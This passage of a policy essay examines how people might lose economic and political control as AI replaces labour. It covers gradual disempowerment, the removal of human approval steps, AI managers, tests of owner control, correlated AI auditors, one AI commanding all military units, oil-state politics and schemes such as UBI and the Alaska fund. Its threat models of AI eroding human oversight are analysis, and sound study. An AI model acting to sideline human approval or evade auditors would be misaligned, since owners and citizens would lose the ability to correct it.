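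### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from companies to whole societies. It argues that people could lose their influence step by step, without any AI planning to take it. In its account, people steer large institutions explicitly through deliberate choices, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have implicit influence because institutions need people in order to function, which limits how badly institutions can treat them. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence matters more, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

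A shop sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and workers receive about 60 per cent of income. If AI does the work instead, that income no longer goes to them, and producers have less reason to make what people want.

Culture has also depended on people. An idea that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who believed it. States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and would have less reason to respond to voters once machines filled those roles.

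Kulveit and colleagues argue that one of these systems can influence the others for the worse as well as correct them, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape public opinion and the law. Trying to fix a problem can also move it somewhere else. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, people regain an income, but they now depend on a government that no longer relies on their work.

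People's loss of control might look like success at first. Output would rise, people could live better than today, and elections and shareholders' meetings would continue. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They think it could become absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford even necessities.

### Would the people at the top lose control too?

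Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can lose their wages without anything passing to AI. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the people who own capital, and they can have AIs invest for them. Even if AIs do earn wages, competition among copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to concentrate in the hands of a few people. He guesses that a world where AI is aligned and everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

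He also doubts that leaving decisions to AI means losing control. An owner may get more of what she wants through a loyal and more capable agent than by deciding everything herself. And if the danger grows slowly, people can study it and respond. He finds it hard to see why a few dozen political and business leaders would fail to agree on a way to stop if truthful AI advisers were warning them.

Kulveit answered that much depends on whom the AI serves. He thought a ministry's AI would probably serve the ministry as an institution, and the minister might only sign what the AI produced. He gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects British taxes in the king's name, although the king has no say in how much it collects or how the government spends the money. Davidson asked why the people in charge would not foresee this and change the AI's goals.

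The British monarchy supports part of each position. It shows that a formal title can outlast the power that came with it by centuries. But kings lost that power partly by force, not only by delegating too much. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after an invasion that leading English politicians had invited.

In a follow-up, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that specialists tend to rely on systems they do not study. An economist may assume that the state will regulate markets, while someone who studies the state may assume that public opinion will restrain it. Each assumption is reasonable alone, but all of these systems would be growing less dependent on people at the same time.

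In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička raises a different objection, that the feedback in such scenarios always makes the danger worse. People notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes before the technology arrives. The American state laws against AI personhood are an early example. Such resistance is a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into powerlessness, though it could also fail or cause serious conflict.

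Davidson's main objection is less comforting for the nurse than for humanity as a whole. If thirty executives and officials end up in control, humans are still in charge, but she isn't one of the thirty. In both his scenario and Kulveit's, her shares could be valid but would give her little influence over the companies she partly owns.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Davidson expects leaders to keep the power to overrule their AIs. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* describes why they might give it up. Once AI does most of a government's work, people become the slowest step in every decision, because they know much less than the systems and need sleep. In a war, an AI could organise a counter-attack before anyone had woken the president. States that remove people from the process gain an advantage, and their rivals have to do the same or lose. Officials still receive a report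 and a list of options, but their approval becomes a formality.

Suppose an AI needs one minute to plan a response and a minister needs an hour to approve it. Making the AI faster can save at most one minute, while removing the approval step makes the whole process 61 times as fast. As the AI gets faster, the minister accounts for a larger share of the delay, so the pressure to remove the approval step grows even if the minister is no slower than before.

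This pressure is strongest where being first decides the outcome, as in missile defence or high-speed trading. A company choosing where to build a factory loses little by waiting a day for its board. Governments can also agree to keep a slow step when speed endangers all of them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement is not binding, but it was in both countries' interest. Agreement is harder when one side gains a lot by cheating and the other cannot tell whether a person made the decision.

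### Landowners and industrialists

Owners can also lose control through dilution. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares people relying on capital today to the English landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The landowners held most of the country's wealth and dominated Parliament, and industry needed plenty of capital. But entrepreneurs who had often started with little built many of the mills and ironworks, paid for expansion out of their own profits, and overtook most of the old families.

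Suppose a woman owns 1 of the 100 units of capital that exist. Other people then create 10,000 new units and keep them. She still owns her unit, but her share of the total has fallen from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. Even if all the original owners voted together, they would hold less than 1 per cent. To keep her original share, she would have needed 100 of the new units, a hundred times what she had at the start.

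Owning shares in every company would protect an investor only if she could buy into the new ones early. Suppose each wave of new industries is far larger than everything before it, and those who already own assets get half of each wave. After seven waves, the original owners have about 0.8 per cent of the total. If existing owners get 99 per cent each time, the original owners still have about 93 per cent. Faster growth brings the waves closer together, so a loss of share that took landowners generations could take much less time.

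English landowners lost their position more slowly and less completely than the comparison suggests. They made up more than half of Britain's very richest men until about 1880, a century after the first big cotton mills. Some owned coalfields or the land under growing cities, and the Duke of Westminster's family is still among the richest in the country because it owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia. Cheap American grain hurt the others most by lowering farm rents from the 1870s, and heavier inheritance taxes followed. An owner's fate therefore depends on whether what she already has is in demand in the new economy. The owner of a site with a good power connection may fare better than someone with the same wealth in office buildings.

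### Proving what one owns and is owed

All of this assumes that the owner knows what she owns, but modern investors rarely hold proof of it. The nurse's account is an entry in her fund's records, the fund's shares are entries in a bank's records, and the companies' own registers mostly list Cede & Co., which holds shares on behalf of the American clearing house.

These records can disagree even when nobody is lying. The chief executive of the food company Dole bought out its other shareholders in 2013, and they later won a settlement. Investors submitted apparently valid claims for 49.2 million shares, but only 36.8 million were eligible. Most of the excess came from short sales, in which traders sell borrowed shares, and from late trades that did not yet appear in the central records. A Delaware judge had to leave it to the brokers to work out who should be paid.

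Owners also have to know that the assets exist. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion listed in its accounts probably did not exist. Its auditors had accepted forged bank documents. AI makes it much easier to fake such documents, as well as voices and video calls. It could also make honest accounts harder to check if a company's AI trades thousands of times a second with other AIs at prices that no person can judge. A hidden loss of 1 per cent a year would take 26 per cent of the nurse's fund over thirty years, and she might blame poor markets.

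But forgery and written lies are old problems, and for centuries people relied on notaries, registries and newspapers with reputations to protect. Digital signatures can show who issued a record and whether anyone has changed it, but not whether the issuer told the truth, so owners still need someone to compare the company's figures with those of its bank, customers and suppliers. Reliable records are far more important to people who live only on capital, because if a thief takes it they may have nothing else to live on, whereas a worker who loses her savings still has her next wage.

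### Four tests of control

An owner can check whether legal title still gives her control by asking whether she, or someone who answers to her, can understand what the manager is doing, refuse a decision, replace the manager and sell the asset.

| Test | What failure looks like | What could restore control |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Every report comes from an AI that the manager chose, and no outsider can reproduce the figures | Auditors with direct access to bank and customer records, using a different developer's AI |
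| Refuse | The owner's objection arrives after the deal is done, or refusing would ruin the company | A compulsory delay before large or irreversible decisions |
| Replace | The only candidates are copies of the same model, or the business stops without it | A tested replacement, and a contract that makes the supplier hand over data and passwords |
| Sell | There are no buyers, or every alternative has the same AI manager | Open markets and competing AI suppliers |

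The nurse can pass only the last test herself, because she can sell her fund within a day. For the others, she relies on the fund's managers and on company directors. This is normal today, and it works as long as those people can pass the tests she can't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a loss of influence as permanent only when there is no realistic way to restore it. A shareholder who never votes still has control if she could join others to dismiss the board, but she loses it if the board no longer knows how to run the company without its AI.

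Selling shares is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because an unhappy owner who sells passes the problem to the buyer. If all companies use the same AI manager, an owner who sells shares in one company to buy shares in another still has the same problem.

The third test is whether a company could still function without its current AI, and it is the easiest to fail without noticing. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who relies on an AI adviser and gradually becomes less able to get what she wants without it, although her goals never change. A company could measure its own dependence by running one division for a week with a different supplier's AI or with people. If the division could not function, the board's legal right to remove the AI would give it little control.

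Using several AI auditors helps only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of three auditors misses one fraud in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same fraud about once in a thousand cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they may all miss it once in ten, which makes three no better than one. An auditor chosen and paid by the manager also has a reason to overlook trouble. *The Authority Resolution Framework* recommends that a board committee, internal auditors or an outside firm check who sets the AI agents' instructions, so that the technology department does not supervise itself.

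Fiduciary duties could help too. These are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for someone else, and directors already owe them to their company. An AI cannot owe them under present law, so a court would need to hold a person or company responsible for what the AI did. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Carter 2026) proposes a new type of Delaware company for AI developers, with separate boards for management and technical oversight, as in the German two-board system, and checks that a system must pass before development continues. Fiduciary duties are useful only if the people who owe them have the time, information and power to stop the AI, rather than just being blamed for what it does.

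All of these measures take money or time. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a rule burdens companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and that a country which adopts it alone may fall behind. A one-day delay on large deals does a company little harm if every competitor has to observe it too, but could ruin a company that adopts it alone. Shareholders therefore have reason to want such rules in law, even for companies whose managers they trust.

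## Checking whether voters would keep a claim on the wealth

Shareholders who want legal limits on AI managers have to get them from a legislature. People without shares, who would live on transfers after full automation, would depend on legislatures even more. But Kulveit and colleagues raised the worry that governments serve most people only because governments need them. If so, people could lose their political influence along with their jobs.

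### Why elites extended the vote

Britain's Parliament widened the right to vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, which is puzzling if existing voters expected the new ones to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites did it to prevent revolution, and that they gave votes rather than promising money because nobody would have believed the promise.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich minority governs, and the poor majority can overthrow it only in occasional dangerous years. The elite can buy the poor off in such a year, but the poor know the money will stop once the danger has passed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining the Nobel prize the two shared with Simon Johnson, called this a commitment problem. Giving the poor the vote solves it because they can then set taxes in safe years too.

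Let $D$ be a poor person's yearly income in a democracy, $G$ the part of it that comes from redistribution, $q$ the chance that any given year is dangerous, and $\beta$ the weight she puts on next year compared with this one. Starting from a dangerous year, transfers that the elite pay only in dangerous years give her an average of

$$D-\beta(1-q)G$$

She accepts them only if this is at least as much as she would get from a revolution.

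Suppose the average income is 100, and 80 per cent of people are poor and earn 50. A 40 per cent tax, shared out equally, would raise their income to 70, so $D$ is 70 and $G$ is 20. A revolution would destroy half the economy and divide the rest among the poor, giving them 62.5 each. If $\beta$ is 0.9 and one year in five is dangerous, occasional transfers are worth 55.6, so the elite have to extend the vote to the poor to avoid a revolution. If four years in five are dangerous, the transfers are worth 66.4 and the poor accept them.

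Elites are therefore more likely to redistribute money when the threat of revolution is frequent, and to extend the vote when it is rare. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, created a welfare state.

British taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. The Gini coefficient of income in England and Wales rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871, then fell to 0.44 by 1901. The timing fits the theory only roughly, because much of the tax increase came after 1901. Acemoglu and Robinson also credit the growth of skilled work for the fall in inequality.

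They accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably helped too, especially in winning the vote for women. A right won through a change in values need not disappear if people lose their jobs to AI. But keeping the vote would not guarantee anyone an income. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy does not uniformly reduce after-tax inequality.

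### If nobody needs the voters

The researcher Ben Garfinkel applied this theory to AI in 2021. In Trammell's summary, industrialisation gave economic power to a mass of workers who could easily organise, and they would lose their political power once AI had taken their economic power. Garfinkel added that the rich would have more to fear from voters than they do now. Industrial owners benefited from public schools, which trained their workers, but owners of robots would not. A large class living on transfers might also demand radical redistribution. He expected, without much confidence, that democracy would decline over the coming centuries.

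Strikes have protected democracy directly. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Millions of workers went on strike, officials refused to carry out his orders, and he gave up within days. If machines had run the railways, power stations and ministries, he would have needed only to control the machines.

Automation could make a revolt less likely to succeed, but it could also leave people with less to lose. Suppose security robots halve a revolt's chance of success, and rebels who fail get nothing. The expected income from revolt in the earlier example falls to about 31, so people earning 50 would not revolt. But full automation also takes away their wages. People with no income would gain from revolt even with a one-in-ten chance of success, unless they feared prison or death. On the same figures, a reliable transfer of a little over 6 would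 be enough to prevent a revolt. In this theory, the elite therefore has a reason to pay something unless repression is nearly perfect, but the payment could be very small.

Citizens of today's democracies already have the vote, so they would lose their claim on the wealth only if someone took the vote away or made it meaningless. The 2000 model assumes that nobody can withdraw it. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) drops that assumption and lets the rich attempt a coup. Men in Argentina gained an effective vote in 1912, but coups ended democracy there in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

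In the earlier example, each rich person earns 300 before tax and keeps 220 in a democracy. A coup that destroys half of one year's income leaves her with 150 that year, a loss of 70, but she then saves 80 a year in tax and recovers the loss in less than a year. If the poor earned 80 and the rich 180, the same coup would cost her 58 and save her only 32 a year, so recovery would take almost two years. Greater inequality therefore makes a coup more tempting to the rich, and automation could reduce the income a coup destroys by removing the strikes.

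Elected governments might also neglect people without a coup. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments build schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Oil states have less reason to do so. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect governments to depend on AI companies much as oil states depend on oil. They accept that parents may still want human teachers, but doubt that anyone would have a reason to fund the schools. A state that taxed AI companies to pay a basic income might also fall behind its rivals.

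Pensioners keep a claim on the wealth even though most no longer work or serve in the army. Social Security is one of the American government's largest expenses. Pensioners vote, and politicians who threaten their benefits risk losing office. But most pensioners earned those benefits by working, and their children expect to receive the same, so their example is less reassuring for someone who has never had a job.

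### From market power to political power

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) extends these worries to a catastrophe in which most people live in misery or die. He calls this a "tail risk", an outcome at the far end of what is possible, and accepts that AI may resemble earlier waves of automation. He describes three mechanisms that could amplify AI's effects: concentration of the economy, the collapse of democratic and egalitarian institutions, and a fall in people's own productivity.

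The path starts with governments that want faster growth and fear falling behind China. They exempt AI developers from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, and guard their models against theft. They may also restrict competition so that a few favoured firms can move faster. These firms can then borrow cheaply and buy their suppliers and customers.

Other companies become dependent on the leading AI developers. A company that has dismissed its staff and reorganised around one developer's AI cannot easily go back. If it earns $10 million a year with that AI and $2 million with the best alternative, the developer can charge up to $8 million a year before the company would do better to switch. If the leading developers also avoid undercutting one another, they can take much of the profit of the industries that use AI.

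AI companies would then have several ways to influence governments. They could pay for lobbying and political campaigns. Once income tax revenue collapsed, governments would have to raise more from these companies, which could bargain over how governments spent the money. The companies could also refuse service to a critic or a whole country, or quietly supply a worse model without the victim being able to prove it.

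Carvalho's second mechanism, which does not need a monopoly, is that owners who no longer need workers have less reason to support schools, health care or a basic income. A rich family could convert its car factory to make household robots, which would cook, clean and grow food on the family's land. The family would then sell nothing and pay no wages, leaving the government fewer transactions to tax. Cameras and robots could suppress protest. Carvalho cites research showing that Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the systems reduced unrest.

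The third mechanism is that people might stop learning skills. Suppose an AI improves from beating half of human programmers to beating 85 per cent, and many students decide that programming is not worth the effort. The same AI may then beat 95 per cent of the next generation without having improved further. Employers automate more of the work, which gives later students even less reason to learn.

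Each step is plausible, but the outcome requires many of them to happen and few people to resist. If each of five steps had a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent. This is only an illustration, since Carvalho gives no probabilities and says the second and third mechanisms could operate without the first. He also thought DeepSeek's cheap model, released in January 2025, had made a monopoly less likely, though a few companies could still dominate the applications built on cheap models.

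His own account of the present gives another reason for doubt, because he argues that rich countries cannot dismantle their welfare states without political consequences that rule it out, and uses Social Security as his example. The worst outcome would require voters to lose the power to protect such programs before they saw that outcome coming. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects AI to strain advanced democracies but thinks that growth and their governments' ability to respond may soften the effects.

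Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators by lot, helping other rich countries build their own AI, and using competition law to limit how much of the economy anyone controls. Control can be much more concentrated than ownership. In his example, someone who owns 51 per cent of a company has it buy 51 per cent of ten others, and each of those buys 51 per cent of ten more. The owner then controls companies worth $300 billion but is entitled to only about 30 per cent of their profits.

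### What oil did to governments

Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when a government's income does not depend on its people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals were also associated with authoritarianism, but exports of crops and other commodities were not.

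Ross tested three explanations and found some support for each. First, governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support. Second, they can pay for stronger security forces. Third, growth based on oil may not bring the education and new kinds of work that help people organise.

But comparing countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil, and Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800. They did not find that countries became less democratic, or failed to become more democratic, as they relied more on oil and minerals. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also found no robust long-run effect of oil income on democracy, civil liberties or political rights.

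Ross did not accept this conclusion. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) argued that a change in the 1970s is hard to see in two centuries of data. Many governments took over their oil industries in that decade and began collecting profits that had gone to foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil harms democracy mainly when its profits go straight to the rulers. A government that seized its AI companies might then become less answerable to voters than one that had to tax many private owners.

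Norway and Equatorial Guinea have used such income very differently. When Norway found oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, working courts and a critical press. Its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. Equatorial Guinea had been a dictatorship for most of the time since independence when large-scale oil production began there in the 1990s. Teodoro Obiang, who took power in a coup in 1979, and a small circle around him kept most of the money.

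This supports the idea that good institutions need to exist before the wealth arrives, but a comparison of two countries cannot prove it. A LessWrong reader of *The Intelligence Curse* raised this objection to the essays' comparison of Norway with Congo, which differ in too many other ways. Drago and Laine also cite a more closely matched pair, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received slightly over $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

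Democracy cannot explain that difference, because neither country was a democracy. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in Dhofar province when he came to power in 1970. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help people after automation, because a ruler could stop paying once surveillance and armed drones had removed it.

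Oil states also still depend on human soldiers, clerks and engineers, who can refuse to work. A fully automated state would not need them, so even if Haber and Menaldo are right about oil, their result gives only limited reassurance about AI.

### Do the rich already get their way?

Barnett and colleagues offer people without capital a reassurance that depends on the rich having little political power. As evidence for this, they cite the survival of progressive taxes and large welfare programmes, and research showing that campaign spending has little effect on how people vote.

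Research on elections mostly supports them. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigning and estimated that campaign contact changed almost nobody's choice of candidate in general elections. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed about 40 studies of whether donations affected legislators' votes, and about three quarters of the results showed no significant effect or an effect opposite to the one expected.

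Research on which policies governments adopt is less reassuring. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to American policy from 1981 to 2002. The government adopted about 45 per cent of the changes that four fifths of affluent people supported, but only 18 per cent of those that one fifth of them supported. After accounting for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, Gilens and Page found that the average citizen's view made almost no difference to whether a change was adopted.

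That result is weaker than it sounds, because rich and middle-income people usually want the same things. In 2017 Alexander Branham and colleagues found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the same proposals, and that the rich won 53 per cent of those disputes. But pollsters ask only about issues that have already reached public debate, so neither study can show how often the rich keep a proposal off the agenda.

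Welfare programmes show that the rich do not always win, but not how they would do against voters who had no labour to withhold. The rich would also have more to spend and more to protect. If a tax would cost them $10 trillion a year, spending $100 billion to stop it would be worthwhile even if that raised their chances of stopping it by only 2 percentage points.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects more generally that law and democracy do not simply ratify the interests of owners. The fight over Britain's 1909 budget supports him. The House of Lords, where landowners had great influence, rejected the budget, which would have taxed land and high incomes. In 1911, after two general elections and a threat to create hundreds of new peers, the Lords gave up their power to block such budgets. They lost under the constitution's own rules, but many of the voters who beat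 them also did work the country could not do without, in mines, docks and railways, so the episode does not show that the rules alone would have been enough.

### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel do not think democracy has to depend on work. As long as democracy lasts, they expect redistribution to become easier, since a government would no longer have to let people keep high incomes to encourage effort. They also argue that real power may come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production, so even people without jobs might have to be given a say if they could do enough damage. People once got fit through physical work and now go to the gym, and Trammell and Patel suggest that societies could likewise find a deliberate way to keep power widely shared.

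Their example of destructive power is a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him. This would be a terrible basis for democracy. If 100 million adults could each release a virus, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, there would be about 100 releases a year, and most of the victims would be other ordinary people. Governments would have a strong reason to watch everyone, and they would find it hard to negotiate an end to the threat because no leader could promise that all 100 million would hold back after a deal.

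Trammell and Patel hope people can have enough power to demand a say but not enough to "bring the world to its knees". Strikes often gave workers this kind of power, because they could stop a factory and start it again once they had an agreement. In an automated economy, an equivalent might let local councils cut off electricity to data centres, or require approval from several elected bodies before a government could deploy its security robots. Such powers would have to come from law, so they would be only as secure as the courts and the people or machines that carried out the courts' orders.

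### What makes a claim hard to withdraw

Legal entrenchment can protect a claim even when a government wants to cut it. Illinois's constitution forbids cuts to public employees' pensions, and in 2015 the state's highest court struck down a law that reduced them. Social Security has no such protection. The Supreme Court held in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers do not own their future benefits and that Congress can change them.

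Social Security has survived mainly because so many people receive it or expect to. In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed moving part of it into private accounts, but Congress never voted on the plan, even though his party controlled both houses. But in 1996 Congress had abolished the main cash welfare programme for poor families, which supported about 12 million people, mostly children. A payment to every adult would therefore probably be safer than one that went only to people who had lost their jobs, even if both gave the unemployed the same amount.

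People may also be safer if they receive assets and not only transfers. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that land reform or wider education can make democracy more stable if the reform is hard to reverse, because voters then need less redistribution later and the rich gain less from a coup. But they warn that owners who see such a reform coming may turn to a coup to prevent it, as in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. A government would have a better chance of surviving a coup attempt if it spread ownership while workers could still strike.

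All of these protections depend on who controls the weapons. Drago and Laine cite research on ancient warfare finding that scarce bronze weapons concentrated power in a small warrior elite, while cheaper iron ones spread it more widely by letting whole armies fight. Soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991, leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but the unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed.

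If a coup needs ten units and each commander independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is only about 11 per cent. If one AI model controls all ten units, that chance could be 80 per cent. Training the model to refuse unlawful orders would lower the chance, but whoever could retrain the model could remove that refusal from every unit at once.

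## Choosing measures that spread ownership and keep it secure

Voters have the most power to claim a share of AI's wealth while the economy still needs their work. They could demand money or assets, but they would also have to settle who controls the assets, what the government taxes to pay for them, and whether one country can do this alone. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, researchers are still generating ideas and have reached no consensus on policy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic suggests that mass unemployment might call for a basic income, sovereign wealth funds or ways of sharing equity, but says it is less certain about that case than about milder ones.

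### Cash payments

A negative income tax pays people more the less they earn. If the government guaranteed $20,000 a year and withdrew 50 cents for each dollar of other income, someone who earned $20,000 would get $10,000, and someone who earned $40,000 would get nothing. A universal basic income (UBI) would instead pay everyone $20,000 and tax some of it back from the better-off. Paying it to 269.8 million American adults would cost $5.4 trillion a year, slightly more than all federal revenue in 2025. A negative income tax costs far less while most people have jobs, and its cost rises automatically as they lose them.

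Either payment would protect the renter in the earlier example, who had neither wages nor savings. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that governments already know how to do this, because most people are not working at any given time and welfare states support many of them. He adds that more productive technology makes such programmes easier to afford.

But a fixed payment soon becomes small relative to a fast-growing economy. A payment of $20,000 is about 18 per cent of American GDP per adult today and would be under 2 per cent if the economy grew tenfold. A legislature can link the payment to total capital income, but Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for the payment to rise more slowly. They also note that no country has yet made a UBI permanent.

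Cash payments also do nothing to slow automation. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms that replace workers reduce demand for one another's products, and they automate more than is good even for their combined profits. Neither a UBI nor a tax on capital income changes their incentive to automate. Giving workers shares reduces the excess automation, but only a tax on automation eliminates it. The comparison does not cover whether a legislature would pass such a tax.

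### Which policy would people regret least?

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies that governments could use to manage the disruption. They consider each policy's effect on people's agency and democratic power, its effect on their welfare, its feasibility, and whether it would last across different scenarios. Jacobs and Imas are economists at Google DeepMind, though the DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, describes its pieces as conversation starters that do not give Google's official view.

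A Google DeepMind research paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers twenty-four policies on jobs, welfare and tax, in futures that range from a mild shock to an economy without human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy of introducing measures in phases, with a negative income tax at the centre and support for particular industries. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, also see value in policies that would work in several futures.

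A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best available policy would have. A common rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The scores below are invented to show how the rule works.

| | Mild disruption | Full automation | Full automation, and the government stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative income tax | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Shares for every citizen | 4 | 9 | 7 |

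If a planner considers only mild disruption and full automation, the negative income tax is the better choice, because its largest regret is 3 and that of the shares is 4. Adding the future in which the government stops paying raises the tax's largest regret to 6 and makes the shares the better choice. A recommendation based on largest regret therefore depends heavily on whether the planner includes futures in which governments no longer answer to voters.

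The paper's automated evaluation used several agents, which is a quick way to compare many policies. But no country has been through full automation, so the agents had no record of results to draw on. If they are copies of one model, or learned from the same economics literature, they may also make the same mistakes, like the AI auditors with a common blind spot. The recommendation is most persuasive for the next few years, when a negative income tax would cost little if AI displaced few people and would expand if it displaced many.

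### Who controls the capital

The alternative to paying people an income is to give them an asset that produces one. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan 2026) quotes an interview in which Sam Altman says he used to be excited about UBI but would now rather have an ownership share in what AI creates. As the head of OpenAI, he has an obvious interest in how such a scheme works, but the idea has independent support. Growiec and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood that shares in AI companies would act as insurance, since they would pay most in the futures where AI did best.

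In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an article for Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens over capital, setting aside how much governments redistribute.

| Scheme | Who holds the capital | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Hope that the owners keep giving |
| Universal basic income | Private owners | Elect a government that taxes and regulates firms |
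| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Elect a government that is also a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | Vote as shareholders and collect the dividends |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Each citizen | Shut down their own machines as well |

The ranking is not exact. A public fund that votes all its shares together might influence a company more than millions of small shareholders who seldom vote.

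Trammell and Ho accept that a universal basic income could last, as support for pensioners has, because rich taxpayers fund a legal system that makes other rich people pay taxes too. But people who own assets do not have to rely on that arrangement continuing.

Trammell and Ho give several reasons why a government might hand out assets, even though people could buy them with their UBI if assets are safer than cash. People who are used to living on wages may save too little. Wide ownership also protects people other than the owners by making it harder for a few to dominate everyone else. And a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

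Kill switches are the extreme case, which Trammell and Ho include mainly to illustrate the principle. Each citizen would own some equipment and a device that could stop it. If one owner in a thousand used their switch, output might fall by about 0.1 per cent, but if 40 per cent did, the economy would be in serious trouble. A kill switch is therefore more like a strike than a threat to release a virus, which one person could carry out alone. But a switch on a hospital's power supply would be dangerous, and whoever controlled the machines' software might be able to disable the switches.

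### What Alaska and Norway do with their oil money

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state cannot spend the principal unless voters amend the constitution. Since 1982, it has used the fund's earnings to pay a yearly dividend to nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year, including children.

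Alaska's constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's highest court ruled in 2017 that legislators have to approve the dividend each year like any other spending. Since 2018 the state has also used the fund's earnings to pay for public services, so the dividend and services such as schools now draw on the same money.

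Mike Dunleavy won the governorship that year promising to restore the full amount, but the legislature mostly refused to pay it. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, the same amount as in 1982, when prices were less than a third as high. Alaska has no state income tax, so cutting the dividend is one of the main ways to balance the budget. A $1,000 cut costs a poor resident as much as a rich one.

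Alaska therefore shows the risk of relying on universal payments. Legislators reduced the dividend even though nearly every voter received it. But they left the fund's principal alone, and by 2025 the fund was worth more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 for each resident.

Norway's much larger fund pays no dividend to individuals. It invests only abroad, and a guideline that parliament adopted in 2001 limits government spending from the fund to its expected return in a normal year. Parliament put that return at 4 per cent and lowered the figure to 3 per cent in 2017. On a fund of $1.7 trillion, 3 per cent is $51 billion a year, or about $9,000 per Norwegian, and it pays for between a fifth and a quarter of the government's budget. Trammell and Ho point out that this arrangement is closer to universal basic services, which the state provides free, than to a basic income. Parliament could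 drop the guideline by an ordinary vote, and the government exceeded 3 per cent during the pandemic in 2020.

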